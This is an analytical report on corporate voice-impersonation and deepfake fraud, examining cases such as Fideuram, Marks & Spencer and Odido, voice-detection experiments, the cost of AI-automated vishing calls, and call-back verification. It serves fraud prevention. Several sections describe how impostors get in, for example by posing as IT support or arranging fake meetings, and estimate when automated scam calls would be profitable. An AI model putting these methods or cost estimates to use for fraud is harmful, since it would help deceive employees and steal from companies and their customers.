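Fideuram's loss was 386 times the survey's figure of $280,000. The ratio gives a sense of the theft's size, but it doesn't show that a few huge thefts account for most of the money lost, because that also depends on how many smaller losses there are. The survey's figures imply losses of $15 billion a year for every 100,000 organisations, and Fideuram's loss would be only 0.7% of that. Large thefts make up most of the total only if ordinary losses are much rarer or smaller than the survey suggests. There are good reasons to think they are, but in that case $280,000 is the wrong figure to compare with Fideuram's loss.

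Complaints to the FBI are a firmer basis for comparison because they are individual reports. Fideuram's gross loss was more than three times the $30.3 million total reported in the 135 AI-related complaints of business email compromise in 2025.

### Why published cases are unusually large

The public hears of a theft only if someone discovers and reports it, the news gets out, and an editor thinks it worth printing. The last two are more likely when the theft is large. A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are 1,000 successful deepfake frauds, of which 990 cost $100,000 each and ten cost $10 million each. The press reports 1% of the smaller thefts and 80% of the larger ones.

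| | All frauds | Published frauds |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,000 | about 18 |
| Share that cost $10 million | 1% | 45% |
| Average loss | $199,000 | about $4.5 million |

A reader of the news would overestimate the average loss by a factor of about 23, even if every article was accurate.

Even large thefts can stay out of the news for months. The bank Fideuram filed a criminal complaint over the €95 million theft, but the public learned of it only in September, seven months later, when Corriere della Sera reported it. Molesini had resigned on 12 March for what the official statement called personal reasons. Some other thefts of similar size may never become public.

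One large case can also draw attention to smaller ones. The day after the Fideuram story broke, il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026) reported two more frauds, of €24 million and €2 million. La Stampa identifies the other victims as Banca Ifis and a cooperative bank. The €2 million theft from the cooperative bank might otherwise have received little attention outside its region.

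A famous victim also makes a case more likely to be remembered. In 2025 fraudsters imitated the voice of an Italian minister to get nearly €1 million from the businessman Massimo Moratti, a former president of the football club Inter. Reuters still mentioned the case a year later, although the authorities had recovered the money. A similar theft from an unknown company would probably have been forgotten, if anyone had reported it.

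The use of AI makes a fraud more newsworthy. An editor who would ignore another fake email may run a story about a cloned voice, and a company may be less embarrassed to have been fooled by advanced technology than by a simple lie. Published cases therefore probably overstate both AI's share of impersonation fraud and the typical loss.

The same filters matter less for estimating the minimum amount stolen, because every published theft adds to the total however it came to light. The three cases add up to about $263 million before recoveries, if the New York allegations are true. That averages about $120 million a year over the 26 months from January 2024 to February 2026. Companies and individuals reported $3.05 billion in losses from business email compromise to the FBI in 2025. The yearly average for these three cases, which are among the largest known, would be about 4% of that sum, although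 many of the victims were outside the United States and may not have reported their losses to the FBI.

Failed attacks are the hardest to find. The New York investment bank narrowly avoided a loss in October 2024, and the attack became public two years later only because prosecutors included it in a case about other companies' losses. Published cases therefore can't show how often deepfake calls succeed.

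## Cases where a voice or video call opened the way into company systems

A stolen login can cost a company more than any payment the deceived employee could have made. The attackers can threaten to publish the data they took unless the company pays, and the company loses sales while its systems are down.

The most expensive recent intrusions that began with an impostor do not appear to have involved deepfakes. Where someone suspected a deepfake, the companies have reported little or no loss.

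AI use in an intrusion can be classed as shown, suspected or unsupported. It is shown if the company or an investigator has direct evidence, such as an analysed recording or the software itself. It is suspected if a victim or an unnamed source has reported it but nobody has confirmed it. It is unsupported if the evidence points to a human voice, or if nobody who knows the case has mentioned AI. The caller may still have used AI in an unsupported case, since few companies record the calls their staff receive.

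### What one password cost Marks & Spencer

On 17 April 2025, intruders got into the systems of the British retailer Marks & Spencer (M&S). Its chairman, Archie Norman, told MPs that they had used a "sophisticated impersonation" of one of its third-party users and that M&S detected them two days later (Claims Journal, 2025). *M&S & Coop Cyber Incidents 2025*, a set of slides from the British accountancy body ICAEW, adds that the IT service desk had reset the password of a privileged user, someone with wider access than ordinary staff.

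M&S suspended online clothing orders for seven weeks and click-and-collect for nearly four, according to Retail Gazette's *Marks & Spencer expects return to profit growth after cyber attack* (2026). The intruders stole customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and order histories, but no financial details.

Sharecast News gives an estimate of £300 million for the lost operating profit. M&S's *Full Year Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) is consistent with that. Adjusted profit before tax fell by £210 million to £671 million. The £671 million included £100 million from insurers, without which the fall would have been about £310 million. Adjusted profit excludes £131 million of incident-related costs. Adding those to the estimated lost profit gives about £430 million before insurance, or £330 million after it.

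M&S's total loss before insurance is about five times what Fideuram sent to fraudsters, although whoever reset the password presumably had no authority to make payments. Most of the loss was profit on sales that M&S couldn't make, so the criminals could cause it without receiving a comparable sum.

There is no evidence that the attackers used AI. Computer Weekly quotes an outside commentator who thought the impersonation might have involved "deepfake audio or video", but he was guessing from the chairman's phrase. A criminal investigation was still under way when Norman gave evidence, and in the UK Parliament transcript he gives only a "broad outline" of how the attackers got in. Such impersonations usually happen by phone, though neither Norman's phrase nor the ICAEW's summary mentions a call. A cloned voice might not have helped much, because service desk staff at a large retailer deal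 with many people whose voices they don't know.

### Callers who pose as colleagues or IT support

JPMorganChase's August 2026 warning about cloned voices relies on unspecified "recent reporting" and doesn't include a victim's name, the number of companies affected or the cost. Investigators who have studied particular campaigns mostly describe human callers.

One of these campaigns targeted the customer databases that companies keep with Salesforce, a cloud software company. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the attackers repeatedly broke into networks by posing as IT support on the phone. Google was also a victim. Whittaker (2026), in *How a phone call allowed a hacker*, reports that a caller tricked a Google employee and got into a database of customer contacts. Whittaker also reports similar breaches at Cisco, the internet provider Charter and the phone company RingCentral.

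In January 2026, Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* described an expanding campaign against single sign-on accounts, which let an employee open many applications with one login. The security company Silent Push found more than 100 large organisations among the targets, though presumably fewer became victims. Its report, *SLSH Malicious "Supergroup" Targeting 100+ Organizations via Live Phishing Panels*, calls the operation "human-led".

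#### Odido

In the best-documented case, attackers stole data on more than six million people from the Dutch telecoms company Odido in February 2026. Police have a recording of the call, which is rare.

According to Hart van Nederland's *Nederlandse criminelen zaten waarschijnlijk achter megahack Odido* (2026), a man posing as an IT employee phoned Odido's customer service, and the company warned its staff about a possible scam. The attackers phoned again the next day, 6 February, and this time they got in. A warning should be about as effective as it can be after only a day, but a caller who fails with one employee can try another.

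In the successful call, the man told a customer service employee that he had to fix a problem and that she needed to log in to an internal system. Hart van Nederland's *Herken jij deze stem?* (2026) quotes the police as saying that he used so many internal terms that she believed he was a colleague. She entered her login details on a fake page and passed on a verification code.

The hacking group ShinyHunters then demanded €1 million, according to Darroch's *Police believe Dutch gang was behind Odido mass data hack* (2026). Odido refused to pay. Its chief executive said in September that he was "very happy" with that decision, according to Nieuws.nl's *Topman Odido blij* (2026). The group published the data in four batches, which included bank account, passport and driving licence numbers, according to *Odido Data Breach* on Have I Been Pwned, a site where people can check whether their data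 has leaked.

The accounts of the breach give no total for Odido's costs. NL Times' *Some Odido customers switched to VodafoneZiggo* (2026) reports that only a modest number of customers moved to that competitor. The ransom demand comes to about 16 cents per person, which is a poor guide to the harm. If criminals use the stolen numbers for fraud, customers and their banks will bear much of the cost, which will not appear in any estimate of company losses.

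In this case, there is evidence that the caller was human. The Record's *Dutch police trace Odido telco cyberattack to suspected local accomplice* describes him as a Dutch-speaking man whom police are trying to identify. In September they released a recording of his voice, hoping someone would recognise it, which would make little sense if they thought software had produced it. ShinyHunters responded by calling him "our employee" and offering to pay for a lawyer, according to Hart van Nederland's *Odido-hackers dreigen met nieuwe aanval na vrijgeven stem verdachte* (2026). The group may be bluffing about its support for him, but it had no obvious reason to invent a human caller.

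#### BlackFile

Another group, which called itself BlackFile, hired people to make its calls. In *Welcome to BlackFile*, Larsen, McLellan and colleagues (2026) estimate that the group targeted dozens of organisations in North America, Australia and the United Kingdom. The callers usually claimed to be from the company's IT department and often rang employees on their personal mobile phones. In one case the group downloaded more than a million files.

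As part of its extortion, the group left threatening voicemails for senior executives and, in severe cases, resorted to swatting, which is making a false emergency report to send armed police to someone's home. Its opening demands were typically in the millions of dollars but often dropped to the low six figures once a victim negotiated. Larsen and colleagues do not report how many victims paid. Even if 50 had paid $300,000 each, the total would be $15 million, about a seventh of what Fideuram sent to fraudsters. The costs of investigations, legal advice and lost business would be additional.

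Google doesn't mention synthetic voices in its account. The callers could have used voice software without Google noticing, but a group that could automate these calls equally well would have had less reason to hire anyone.

Whittaker writes that the top voice-phishing hackers do not use AI. He has reported on such attacks for years and heard from hacking groups about their methods. Criminals' accounts of what they do aren't reliable, but the police recording and Google's findings support his claim. Callers who pose as IT support also have little need to sound like a particular person.

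#### The hedge funds

In early August 2026, attackers targeted several of the largest American investment firms. *Major Hedge Funds Targeted in Wave of Attempted Cyberattacks* (2026), a Bloomberg article in Claims Journal, names Point72, Millennium, Two Sigma and Citadel and mentions several private equity firms. Two Sigma said it had no sign that its data or systems were affected. Point72 told investors that it had been attacked but that no client information initially appeared to have been stolen.

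Of the login campaigns, these attacks are the most likely to have used voice cloning, but the evidence is thin. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the attack featured vishing, in which criminals "use technology to mimic voices". That phrase could describe these calls or just define vishing. Cohen (2026), in *Point72, Citadel among hedge funds hit by AI vishing attacks*, says outright that the hackers used voice cloning. Two Sigma's statement mentions vishing but not cloned voices, and the other three firms declined to comment.

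Voice cloning seems less necessary in another account. 金融界's *华尔街大型对冲基金遭遇网络攻击，Point 72和城堡被盯上* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, cites a source who said that the callers who targeted one fund posed as its support staff to get the logins for employees' authentication apps. Support staff seldom have voices that everyone knows. The use of cloning should therefore be graded "suspected", at least until one of the firms publishes an analysis of a recording.

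The JPMorganChase warning appeared two weeks after these attacks. If the "recent reporting" it mentions was about them, the warning is not independent evidence that criminals were using cloned voices.

On 22 August, attackers linked to ShinyHunters phoned the security company ReliaQuest and obtained a working login. Health-ISAC's *ShinyHunters-Linked Social Engineering and Identity-Targeting Campaign* (2026) reports that they got no further than a dashboard, because the company's systems also checked whether the device was trusted. A survey could correctly count ReliaQuest as a vishing victim, even though the attackers reached no customer or company data.

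### Fake video meetings that deliver malicious software

In the second kind of intrusion, the attacker invites an employee to a video meeting and uses it as a pretext to get malware onto the employee's computer. In February 2026, Mandiant described the best-documented recent example, an attack on a cryptocurrency company by a North Korean group it calls UNC1069.

The group first wrote to the victim on Telegram from the hijacked account of an executive at another cryptocurrency company, according to The Record. After some friendly conversation, the victim accepted an invitation to a half-hour Zoom meeting. The meeting was fake and ran on the attackers' own servers. The victim reported seeing a video, apparently a deepfake, of the chief executive of another cryptocurrency company.

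The attackers deployed several malicious programs but are not known to have stolen anything. TechRadar's *North Korean hackers use AI-generated video to deliver malware* calls the attack unsuccessful, presumably because the group did not get the cryptocurrency it was after.

AI use is only suspected here, because Mandiant could not recover forensic evidence of it and relied on the victim's description. Mandiant noted that the trick resembled an earlier incident in which attackers had allegedly used deepfakes, but that allegation is also unconfirmed. The attackers could instead have played genuine footage of the chief executive from an interview or an earlier call, which would have been enough if the victim only had to see a familiar face before the supposed meeting moved on to something else.

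The hijacked account may have mattered more than the video. A message from a real contact's account gives the recipient little reason to be suspicious, and the victim had already agreed to the meeting before the video appeared. In the Arup fraud, by contrast, the employee distrusted the written message until the video conference. So a fake meeting can create trust or maintain it, and a deepfake adds much less when the victim is already convinced.

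### Applicants who are not who they claim to be

The third kind of intruder gets into company systems by being hired. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that sells security training, reported that it had hired a software engineer who turned out to be a North Korean using a stolen American identity. The applicant had passed a background check and four video interviews. The new employee's work laptop began loading malicious software as soon as it arrived. KnowBe4's security staff isolated the laptop, and the company said it had lost no data.

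KnowBe4 said the photo on the application was a stock picture altered with AI. Its account does not show that AI was used in the interviews, where it described a real person on screen who looked like the photo. Altering a photo to resemble the applicant is much easier than altering the applicant's face throughout four live conversations.

In the largest prosecuted scheme, an Arizona woman helped North Korean workers get remote jobs at more than 300 American companies. A US court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. The scheme brought in over $17 million, or roughly $55,000 per company, much of it pay for work the impostors did. The case rested on stolen identities and on company laptops that she kept at her home to make the workers appear to be in the United States. It did not depend on deepfakes and provides no evidence that the workers used AI.

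Both cases are consistent with the FBI's observation that fake applicants seldom cause large direct losses. A few could still do great damage, because an employee has legitimate access for months and a company may not connect a later data theft with someone it hired. But even a disastrous theft by such an employee would not necessarily be a loss due to deepfakes, since a false identity and a willing helper were enough to get the jobs in the Arizona case.

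### Whether intrusions support the claim of disproportionate harm

| Case | Companies | Consequences and published cost | Who established the facts | Evidence for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M&S, 2025 | 1 | Online clothing sales stopped for seven weeks; about £430 million before insurance | The company | Absent |
| Odido, 2026 | 1 | Data on over six million people published; €1 million demanded but not paid | Dutch police | Absent; police released the caller's voice |
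| BlackFile, 2026 | Dozens targeted | Data theft; demands from millions down to low six figures | Google | Absent; the group hired callers |
| Hedge funds, 2026 | Four named, several others | No client data known to be stolen; no cost published | Unnamed sources and Two Sigma | Suspected |
| Fake Zoom meeting, 2026 | 1 | Malicious software deployed; no known theft | Mandiant and the victim | Suspected |
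| KnowBe4, 2024 | 1 | Malicious software on one laptop; no data lost | The company | Shown for the photo only |
| Arizona scheme, sentenced 2025 | Over 300 | Over $17 million, much of it pay | A US court | Absent |

These cases add to the evidence that a single impersonation can do enormous damage. About one in nine of the intrusions that Mandiant traced in 2025 began with voice phishing, and the loss at M&S shows how much an impostor can cost a company without persuading anyone to send money. But the cases weaken the claim that deepfakes are responsible, because there is no evidence of AI use in any of those with large losses.

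The three payment frauds described earlier add up to about $263 million, if the New York allegations are true. Counting the M&S attack as a deepfake case would roughly triple that total, based on one commentator's guess. The average cost of a voice-phishing breach can't be used as the cost of a deepfake attack either, because it also includes attacks not known to have used deepfakes.

The Odido caller and BlackFile's hired callers were evidently skilled, so callers without AI may succeed about as often as callers with it when they pose as an IT employee the target doesn't know. If so, AI would have contributed little to these intrusions, even if some of the callers had used it.

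The table can't rule out that deepfakes caused some large intrusion, because most of the calls behind these attacks are not public and the true cause may never come out. Since losses are heavy-tailed, one proven voice clone in a case the size of M&S would outweigh all the others in the table.

For now, AI seems more likely to change the number of these attacks than the damage each one does. ShinyHunters needed a man who spoke Dutch and knew how an IT department talks, and BlackFile had to pay its callers. Whittaker does not rule out that AI will make such attacks easier for some newcomers. An AI voice agent that spoke good Dutch could have phoned many Odido employees on the same afternoon. If it had got in, the attackers would have stolen the same customer data as they did with a human caller. Such agents would raise AI's share of both attacks and losses, so total damage could grow a great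 deal while the disproportion ratio stayed near 1.

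## Experiments on synthetic voices and automated callers

Investigators seldom learn exactly what the victim of a fraudulent call heard, or how many other people hung up on the same caller. Researchers running an experiment know both, because they choose the voices and count the refusals. Some have tested whether people can recognise synthetic speech, and others have tested how often people do what an automated caller asks. In several of these experiments, listeners could hardly tell cloned voices from real ones, and an automated caller obtained confidential information for less than a dollar per success. None of these experiments tested whether an employee would approve a large payment.

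### Recognising synthetic speech

Bhatti and colleagues played the openings of 16 scam calls to 22 Americans online and asked whether each voice was human or AI. The four scripts were a bank warning, a tax problem, a lottery win and a game-show prize. One man and one stock synthetic voice each delivered every script twice, once calmly and once urgently, making eight human clips and eight AI clips. The researchers wrote hesitations such as "uh" into the scripts, so both voices hesitated in the same places.

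On average, participants identified six of the 16 clips correctly, or 37.5%. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for five of the eight human clips. Participants took pauses, filler words and breathing as signs of a human, although synthetic voices can have them too. They took flat or very smooth delivery as a sign of AI, which led them to misjudge some of the human recordings. Many were confident in their wrong answers.

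The listeners' score of 37.5% is below the 50% expected from guessing. Most of the shortfall probably comes from the scoring, because the researchers counted "uncertain" answers as wrong. If listeners had answered "uncertain" a quarter of the time and guessed the rest, they would have scored 37.5% on average. The published answers for each clip imply that the actual share of "uncertain" answers was between 11% and 21%. Leaving those answers out raises the accuracy to between 42% and 47%, and a few recordings that misled listeners into the wrong answer could account for the remaining gap.

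The study also reports a measure called d′ ("d prime"), which compares how often listeners say "AI" when the voice is synthetic with how often they say it when the voice is human:

d′ = z(share of synthetic voices called AI) − z(share of human voices called AI)

The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Listeners who answer "AI" for 69% of synthetic voices and 31% of human voices have a d′ of about 1. If the two shares are equal, d′ is 0 and an answer of "AI" is no evidence that the voice is synthetic. "Uncertain" answers can lower both shares equally, so a score below 50% is compatible with the d′ of about 0 that Bhatti and colleagues found.

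The study used few listeners, only two synthetic voices and clips of 10 to 15 seconds, so the result may not hold for other voices or longer calls. Listeners also couldn't question the caller. Because the stock voices didn't imitate anyone, the study can't show whether a clone would pass for a particular executive.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) compares single sentences spoken by 40 people, by clones of their voices, and by 40 generic voices invented by software. One group of 50 British listeners heard the real people and the invented voices. They called the real people human 81% of the time and the invented voices human 41% of the time, so they could often hear the difference. Another group of 50 heard the clones instead of the invented voices, and called 62% of the real people and 58% of the clones human.

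Both groups heard the same recordings of real people, but the share that listeners called human was 81% in one group and 62% in the other. The convincing clones apparently made people doubt the real voices.

These listeners were much better at spotting generic voices than the listeners in the study by Bhatti and colleagues. The scripted hesitations may explain the difference, because Lavan and colleagues used no recordings with hesitations and removed breaths and noise from all of them. The difference could also be due to the particular voices, or to chance in a study with 22 listeners.

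*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports an experiment with 300 listeners and clones of 220 speakers. Listeners recognised the clones as AI about 60% of the time. They judged longer clips more accurately, so tests with clips of a few seconds may underestimate what someone would notice in a real conversation. Farid co-founded a company that develops detection technology, so he has a commercial interest in the finding that people need help detecting clones.

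The largest of these studies, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026), gave each of 4,100 American adults one recording or transcript to judge. The researchers' summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, reports that participants recognised AI voices 70.3% of the time. They recognised human voices as human only 24.3% to 45.8% of the time, so the 70.3% partly reflects a tendency to judge most callers to be AI, including the human ones.

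| Study | Synthetic voices | Synthetic voices called AI | Human voices called AI | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavan and colleagues | Generic | 59% | 19% | 1.3 |
| Lavan and colleagues | Clones | 42% | 38% | 0.1 |
| Barrington and colleagues | Clones | 61% | 33% | 0.7 |
| Heiding and colleagues | Several AI models | 70% | 54% to 76% | −0.2 to 0.4 |

The last two values of d′ are rough calculations from the shares in the table.

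Suspecting calls as indiscriminately as Heiding's participants did would be useless in an office. If one in 1,000 calls from the finance director were fake, employees who suspected 70% of the fake calls and 54% of the genuine ones would raise about 540 false alarms for each fake call and still miss 30% of the fakes.

In 2024 Diel and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 56 papers on how well people detect deepfakes. According to Bhatti and colleagues, it concluded that human detection is inconsistent and often not good enough to rely on. In the earlier studies that Barrington and colleagues review, people could not tell AI-generated photos of faces from real ones, while their accuracy on video ranged from slightly better than chance to at least 80% for fabricated political speeches. Three studies of voices found accuracies between 70% and 80%, though with older synthesis methods. Brief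 practice did not improve listeners' performance in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*.

Summaries of this research can also be more pessimistic than the results. Bhatti and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Mai and colleagues as finding that accuracy "approaches chance levels", while Barrington and colleagues give its accuracy as 70.4%. People evidently notice signs of fakery in many synthetic voices, but not reliably enough to decide whether to send money.

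### Recognising a particular person

A test of whether people can spot synthetic speech doesn't measure the judgment that matters most in executive impersonation, which is whether the listener accepts the voice as the executive's. An accountant who takes a call from the finance director doesn't normally wonder whether the voice is synthetic. If she knows him well, she would reject a stock voice at once even if it sounded perfectly human, but she may still accept a slightly artificial clone of his voice on a bad line.

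In their other experiment, Barrington and colleagues came closer to it. They played pairs of short recordings to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. The words differed, and the researchers didn't mention AI. These are the median shares of "same person" answers:

| Pair of recordings | Listeners answered "same person" |
|---|---|
| Two recordings of one person | 100% |
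| A person and a clone of that person | 83% |
| Two people with similar voices | 11% |

The researchers report that listeners took a voice clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time. They also paired each speaker with the most similar voice in their collection, which gives a rough idea of how well an impostor without AI would do. Listeners confused these pairs only 11% of the time, so a clone is a much better disguise than a natural resemblance. But a skilled mimic should do better than 11%, and an impostor on the telephone can blame a cold or a poor connection.

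The listeners had never heard these speakers before, and compared each voice with a recording they had heard seconds earlier. An employee compares the caller with her memory of her boss, built up over months or years. She could be harder to fool because she knows how he pauses and which words he uses, but she could also be easier to fool if the familiar tone leads her to overlook small errors.

Two studies suggest that knowing a speaker's voice gives some protection against clones of it. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated clones and recordings of their own voice and a friend's, and 47 strangers rated the same voices. People who knew the speaker found the clones less trustworthy than the recordings, or about equally trustworthy, while strangers tended to find the clones more trustworthy. An employee who seldom speaks to the chief executive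 may be a better target than the executive's assistant, but participants only rated voices and did not have to decide whether to obey a caller.

In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) played German listeners clones of voices they knew. Seventeen students heard a clone of their lecturer, and 65 followers of two online creators heard a clone of the creator they knew better. Many of the followers said they recognised the voice, but often added that it wasn't quite right. The familiar clone did not bring their trust ratings of the speaker significantly closer to their ratings of the real creator than an unfamiliar cloned voice did.

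However, the voice came from an animated character whose stiff face made it obvious that something was artificial, a clue that a telephone call doesn't give. Kuch and colleagues were also studying whether the character would seem to have the real person's personality, so the speaker never asked for anything.

The study closest to an actual impersonation, *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), involved seven pairs of relatives or friends. One member of each pair had their voice cloned, and the other received a scam call in that voice that appeared to come from a trusted number. The researchers found the combination highly persuasive, and participants thought it would work especially well if the caller claimed a family emergency. Seven pairs are far too few for a reliable success rate, and the test can't separate the effect of the voice from that of the number.

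In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), Tu, Doupé and colleagues tried ten kinds of scam call on 3,000 people at a university who didn't know about the study. They reported that a faked caller ID significantly increased the chance that people would reveal their Social Security number. If a recognised caller ID can do that without a recognised voice, some of the success that victims attribute to a cloned voice may be due to the caller ID.

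### Software that conducts the call

In the 2024 ViKing experiment, reported in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, 240 volunteers played a secretary at an invented company and answered the phone with a sheet of company information in front of them. Each received three calls, one of which was an attack. In the attack, the software posed as an IT specialist who wanted the secretary's username and password, a personnel officer who wanted her Social Security number, or another company's chief executive who wanted her boss's direct number. The volunteers did not know that the callers were software or that the study was about fraud. The language model used in the experiment was about three product generations old by late 2026.

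ViKing got what it wanted from 124 of the 240 volunteers, or 52%. The direct number was the easiest to obtain, at 61%, followed by the Social Security number at 50% and the password at 44%. Instructions made a large difference:

| What the volunteers heard beforehand | Disclosed the information |
|---|---|
| Be professional | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Secretaries should not give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
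| The same warning, with examples such as passwords | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| A further warning that telephone fraudsters had already targeted the company | 20 of 60 (33%) |

When the researchers revealed after the calls that the callers were AI, 82% of volunteers said they had recognised this immediately or after a few exchanges. Some may have believed this only in hindsight, but if their answers are right, at least 81 of the 124 people who disclosed something had noticed early on that they were talking to a machine. Recognising synthetic speech protects an employee only if she also sees it as a reason to refuse, and she may not, because people routinely talk to automated systems at banks and delivery companies.

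The success rates would probably be lower in a real office. The secrets were invented, the volunteers lost nothing by revealing them, and helping the caller may have seemed part of the job. But ViKing was also clumsy by 2026 standards. It interrupted people, gave long answers and, in one call, introduced itself by the name of the person it was phoning. In a quarter of calls, it took more than 2.1 seconds on average to reply.

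The ViKing experiment had no human callers for comparison. In the bank test described earlier, female colleagues obtained a username and password from 32% of the employees they phoned, compared with 44% for ViKing. The higher rate doesn't mean that ViKing was more persuasive, because the bank's employees were giving away their own real details.

Heiding and colleagues compared AI voices with human ones. Participants rated the speaker and said whether they would comply with one of five requests: to deal with a problem with a credit card or a Gmail account, to donate money, or to help a grandmother or a sister in trouble. Overall, 16.5% said they would comply with the AI versions or were unsure. Among these, a cloned voice posing as a sister in distress had the highest rate, 36.1%, and the card and Gmail stories had the lowest. For human speakers, the rate was 32.6% with the donation request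 and 24.1% with the grandmother story. The best synthetic voices, including those from the companies Sesame and ElevenLabs, performed about as well as humans in many of the comparisons.

Compliance was more closely linked to how persuasive participants found the caller than to whether they thought the voice was human. This fits the ViKing result and suggests that fraudsters may gain more from a better script than from a better voice.

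The 16.5% includes people who were unsure, and nobody took part in a conversation or paid anything, so it isn't a success rate for automated calls. A live caller could have answered objections, but could also have made mistakes that a recording doesn't. The cloned sister is a weaker test of cloning than it sounds, because participants presumably had to imagine that a stranger's voice was their own sister's. The high figure therefore shows more about the effect of an emergency than about the effect of a familiar voice.

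*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) reports a much larger advantage for AI, citing an experiment in which 46% of people complied with a request from an AI scam agent, compared with 18% for human operators. The paper treats this as direct evidence that AI is better at building trust. But the requests followed a week of romance-style conversation rather than a phone call. Patience and constant availability could explain much of the difference, and they would help less in a two-minute call. They might still matter in executive fraud, where some attackers correspond with an employee for weeks before asking for money.

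### The cost of an automated call

ViKing's calls cost an average of 59 cents each for telephone lines, speech recognition, the language model and the synthetic voice, not counting tests and faulty calls. The scam calls were shorter than the harmless ones and cost about 39 cents each, including 28 cents for the voice. The 240 attempts produced 124 disclosures, at about 75 cents per disclosure. Among the most thoroughly warned volunteers, each disclosure would cost about $1.16.

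The scam calls lasted 109 seconds on average, so an hour of talking cost about $13, and in many countries a human caller would work for less. The advantage of software in 2024 was that a fraudster could start hundreds of calls at once without recruiting or training callers, or paying them while they waited for someone to answer.

In *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, Heiding and colleagues calculate that a fraudster employing human callers at US wages would lose $27 an hour. Three of the six AI models would earn between $1 and $3 an hour, and the other three would lose money. Building the system would take about 260 hours of an engineer's time, worth $16,120. With the profitable models, a single AI caller would have to talk around the clock for between 226 and 655 days to recover that cost.

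Human callers may still be profitable in practice. A gang that paid $27 an hour less than US wages would break even on the same assumptions, and the gangs described earlier evidently found human callers worth paying. The payback time is for one line. A hundred simultaneous calls would recover the cost in two to seven days, if the fraudster could find enough people to phone and the success rate didn't fall.

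The estimates also depend on the amount stolen. At 39 cents a call, a fraudster who takes $2,000 from each victim covers the cost of calling if about one call in 5,100 succeeds. If each theft is $1 million, the fraudster needs only about one success in 2.6 million calls. These figures exclude the costs of finding targets and laundering the money, which cheaper calls do not reduce.

### Effects on frequency and success rates

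The experiments give good reason to expect more automated scam calls. Fraudsters can automate a conversation cheaply, and they don't need a voice that fools everyone, since many people cooperate with a caller they believe to be a machine. In 2026, Bitkom reported a rise in damage from robocalls, which would fit this, although its survey doesn't show how many of those calls used AI.

The increase should be greatest for calls that need little preparation, such as phoning thousands of help desks to ask for passwords or collecting information. ViKing was best at obtaining an executive's direct number, which is of little use by itself but could help someone prepare a more elaborate fraud. Cheap automated calls could therefore increase the number of expensive attacks even if they are never used to request payments.

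Saving a few dollars on the call would not have made many more thefts like those from Fideuram or Arup worthwhile, because the attackers also had to learn about the company, find an employee who could send the money and prepare a believable reason. Software that also did the research could make more such thefts worthwhile, but these experiments didn't test that.

AI's effect on success rates depends on whom the caller impersonates. When the caller poses as a stranger, such as a bank clerk or someone from the IT department, the comparison by Heiding and colleagues suggests AI and human callers succeed about equally often, so the share of losses due to AI is close to zero. That agrees with the intrusions at Odido and elsewhere, where human callers succeeded without AI.

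The share could be much larger when the employee knows the voice. Suppose she pays only if she accepts the voice as her boss's, and her chance of paying then doesn't depend on who is calling. With the figures from Barrington and colleagues, the earlier formula 1 − q/p gives a share of 1 − 11/83, or about 87%. This is more of an upper limit than an estimate, because human impostors don't have to rely on a chance resemblance. They can practise, call from a noisy place or pose as someone the employee has never met, as the supposed lawyers in the New York case allegedly did.

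### Whether an employee would pay

None of the experiments described here tested whether a finance employee would make a large transfer after a phone call from a clone of her own boss. Participants rated voices, answered hypothetical questions or disclosed information, most of it invented. Their responses can't reliably be used to estimate how often employees would send money. If half the volunteers in ViKing's test gave away an imaginary secret, it's still possible that fewer than a tenth of accountants would send $5 million.

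It isn't clear whether the laboratory results overstate or understate how vulnerable employees are to these calls. An employee has more to lose than a volunteer, may know the boss's habits and usually has to follow a payment procedure. But she may also have spent weeks exchanging messages with the fraudsters, and she can't refuse her chief executive as easily as a volunteer can refuse a voice in an online study. Asking volunteers to judge whether a voice is real also prompts them to listen for flaws, which an employee discussing an urgent acquisition has no particular reason to do.

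A company could run a better test on its own staff, with the bank ready to block any payment. It would randomly assign finance employees to receive the same request from a clone of their boss's voice, a human impostor or an unfamiliar lawyer, and count how many tried to send the money. The boss would have to consent to the cloning, and the company would have to treat decently any employees who failed the test. To distinguish a type of caller that succeeds 20% of the time from one that succeeds 10% of the time with reasonable confidence, it would need about 200 employees for each type. Few companies have 600 people who can approve a large payment, so several would have to take part.

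## Call-back verification and other payment controls

Employees can't reliably tell whether a voice is cloned, so a company needs a check that works even when the imitation is perfect. The usual check is call-back verification, in which the employee ends the call and phones the supposed requester on a number already on file. It is cheap and widely used, but fraudsters have still got past it, often by arranging to receive the call themselves.

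### The procedure

A complete check has six steps:

1. Stop. The employee does nothing that the caller or message asks, however urgent it seems.
2. End the contact. She hangs up or leaves the meeting, and doesn't let the caller pass her on to a colleague or lawyer.
3. Take the telephone number from a record that existed before the request, such as the staff directory or a signed contract.
4. Reach the person who supposedly made the request. Leaving a voicemail doesn't count.
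5. Ask that person to state the payee, the amount and the purpose, and confirm the account. If the employee reads the details out, a busy executive may say yes to the wrong payment.
6. Record who confirmed what, when and on which number, and only then release the money.

Few chief executives know a recipient's account number. Brinsa therefore recommends that someone who wasn't on the original call confirm the account, using information the callers didn't supply.

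A call-back tests whether the requester controls a phone line that the company already associates with the executive. A voice clone doesn't give a fraudster control of that line, so when the employee dials the number, the real executive answers and says he didn't make the request. The check works the same way whether the impostor used AI, mimicry or only email, and better cloning software won't weaken it. An incoming call doesn't offer this assurance, even if it shows the right number, because fraudsters can fake caller ID.

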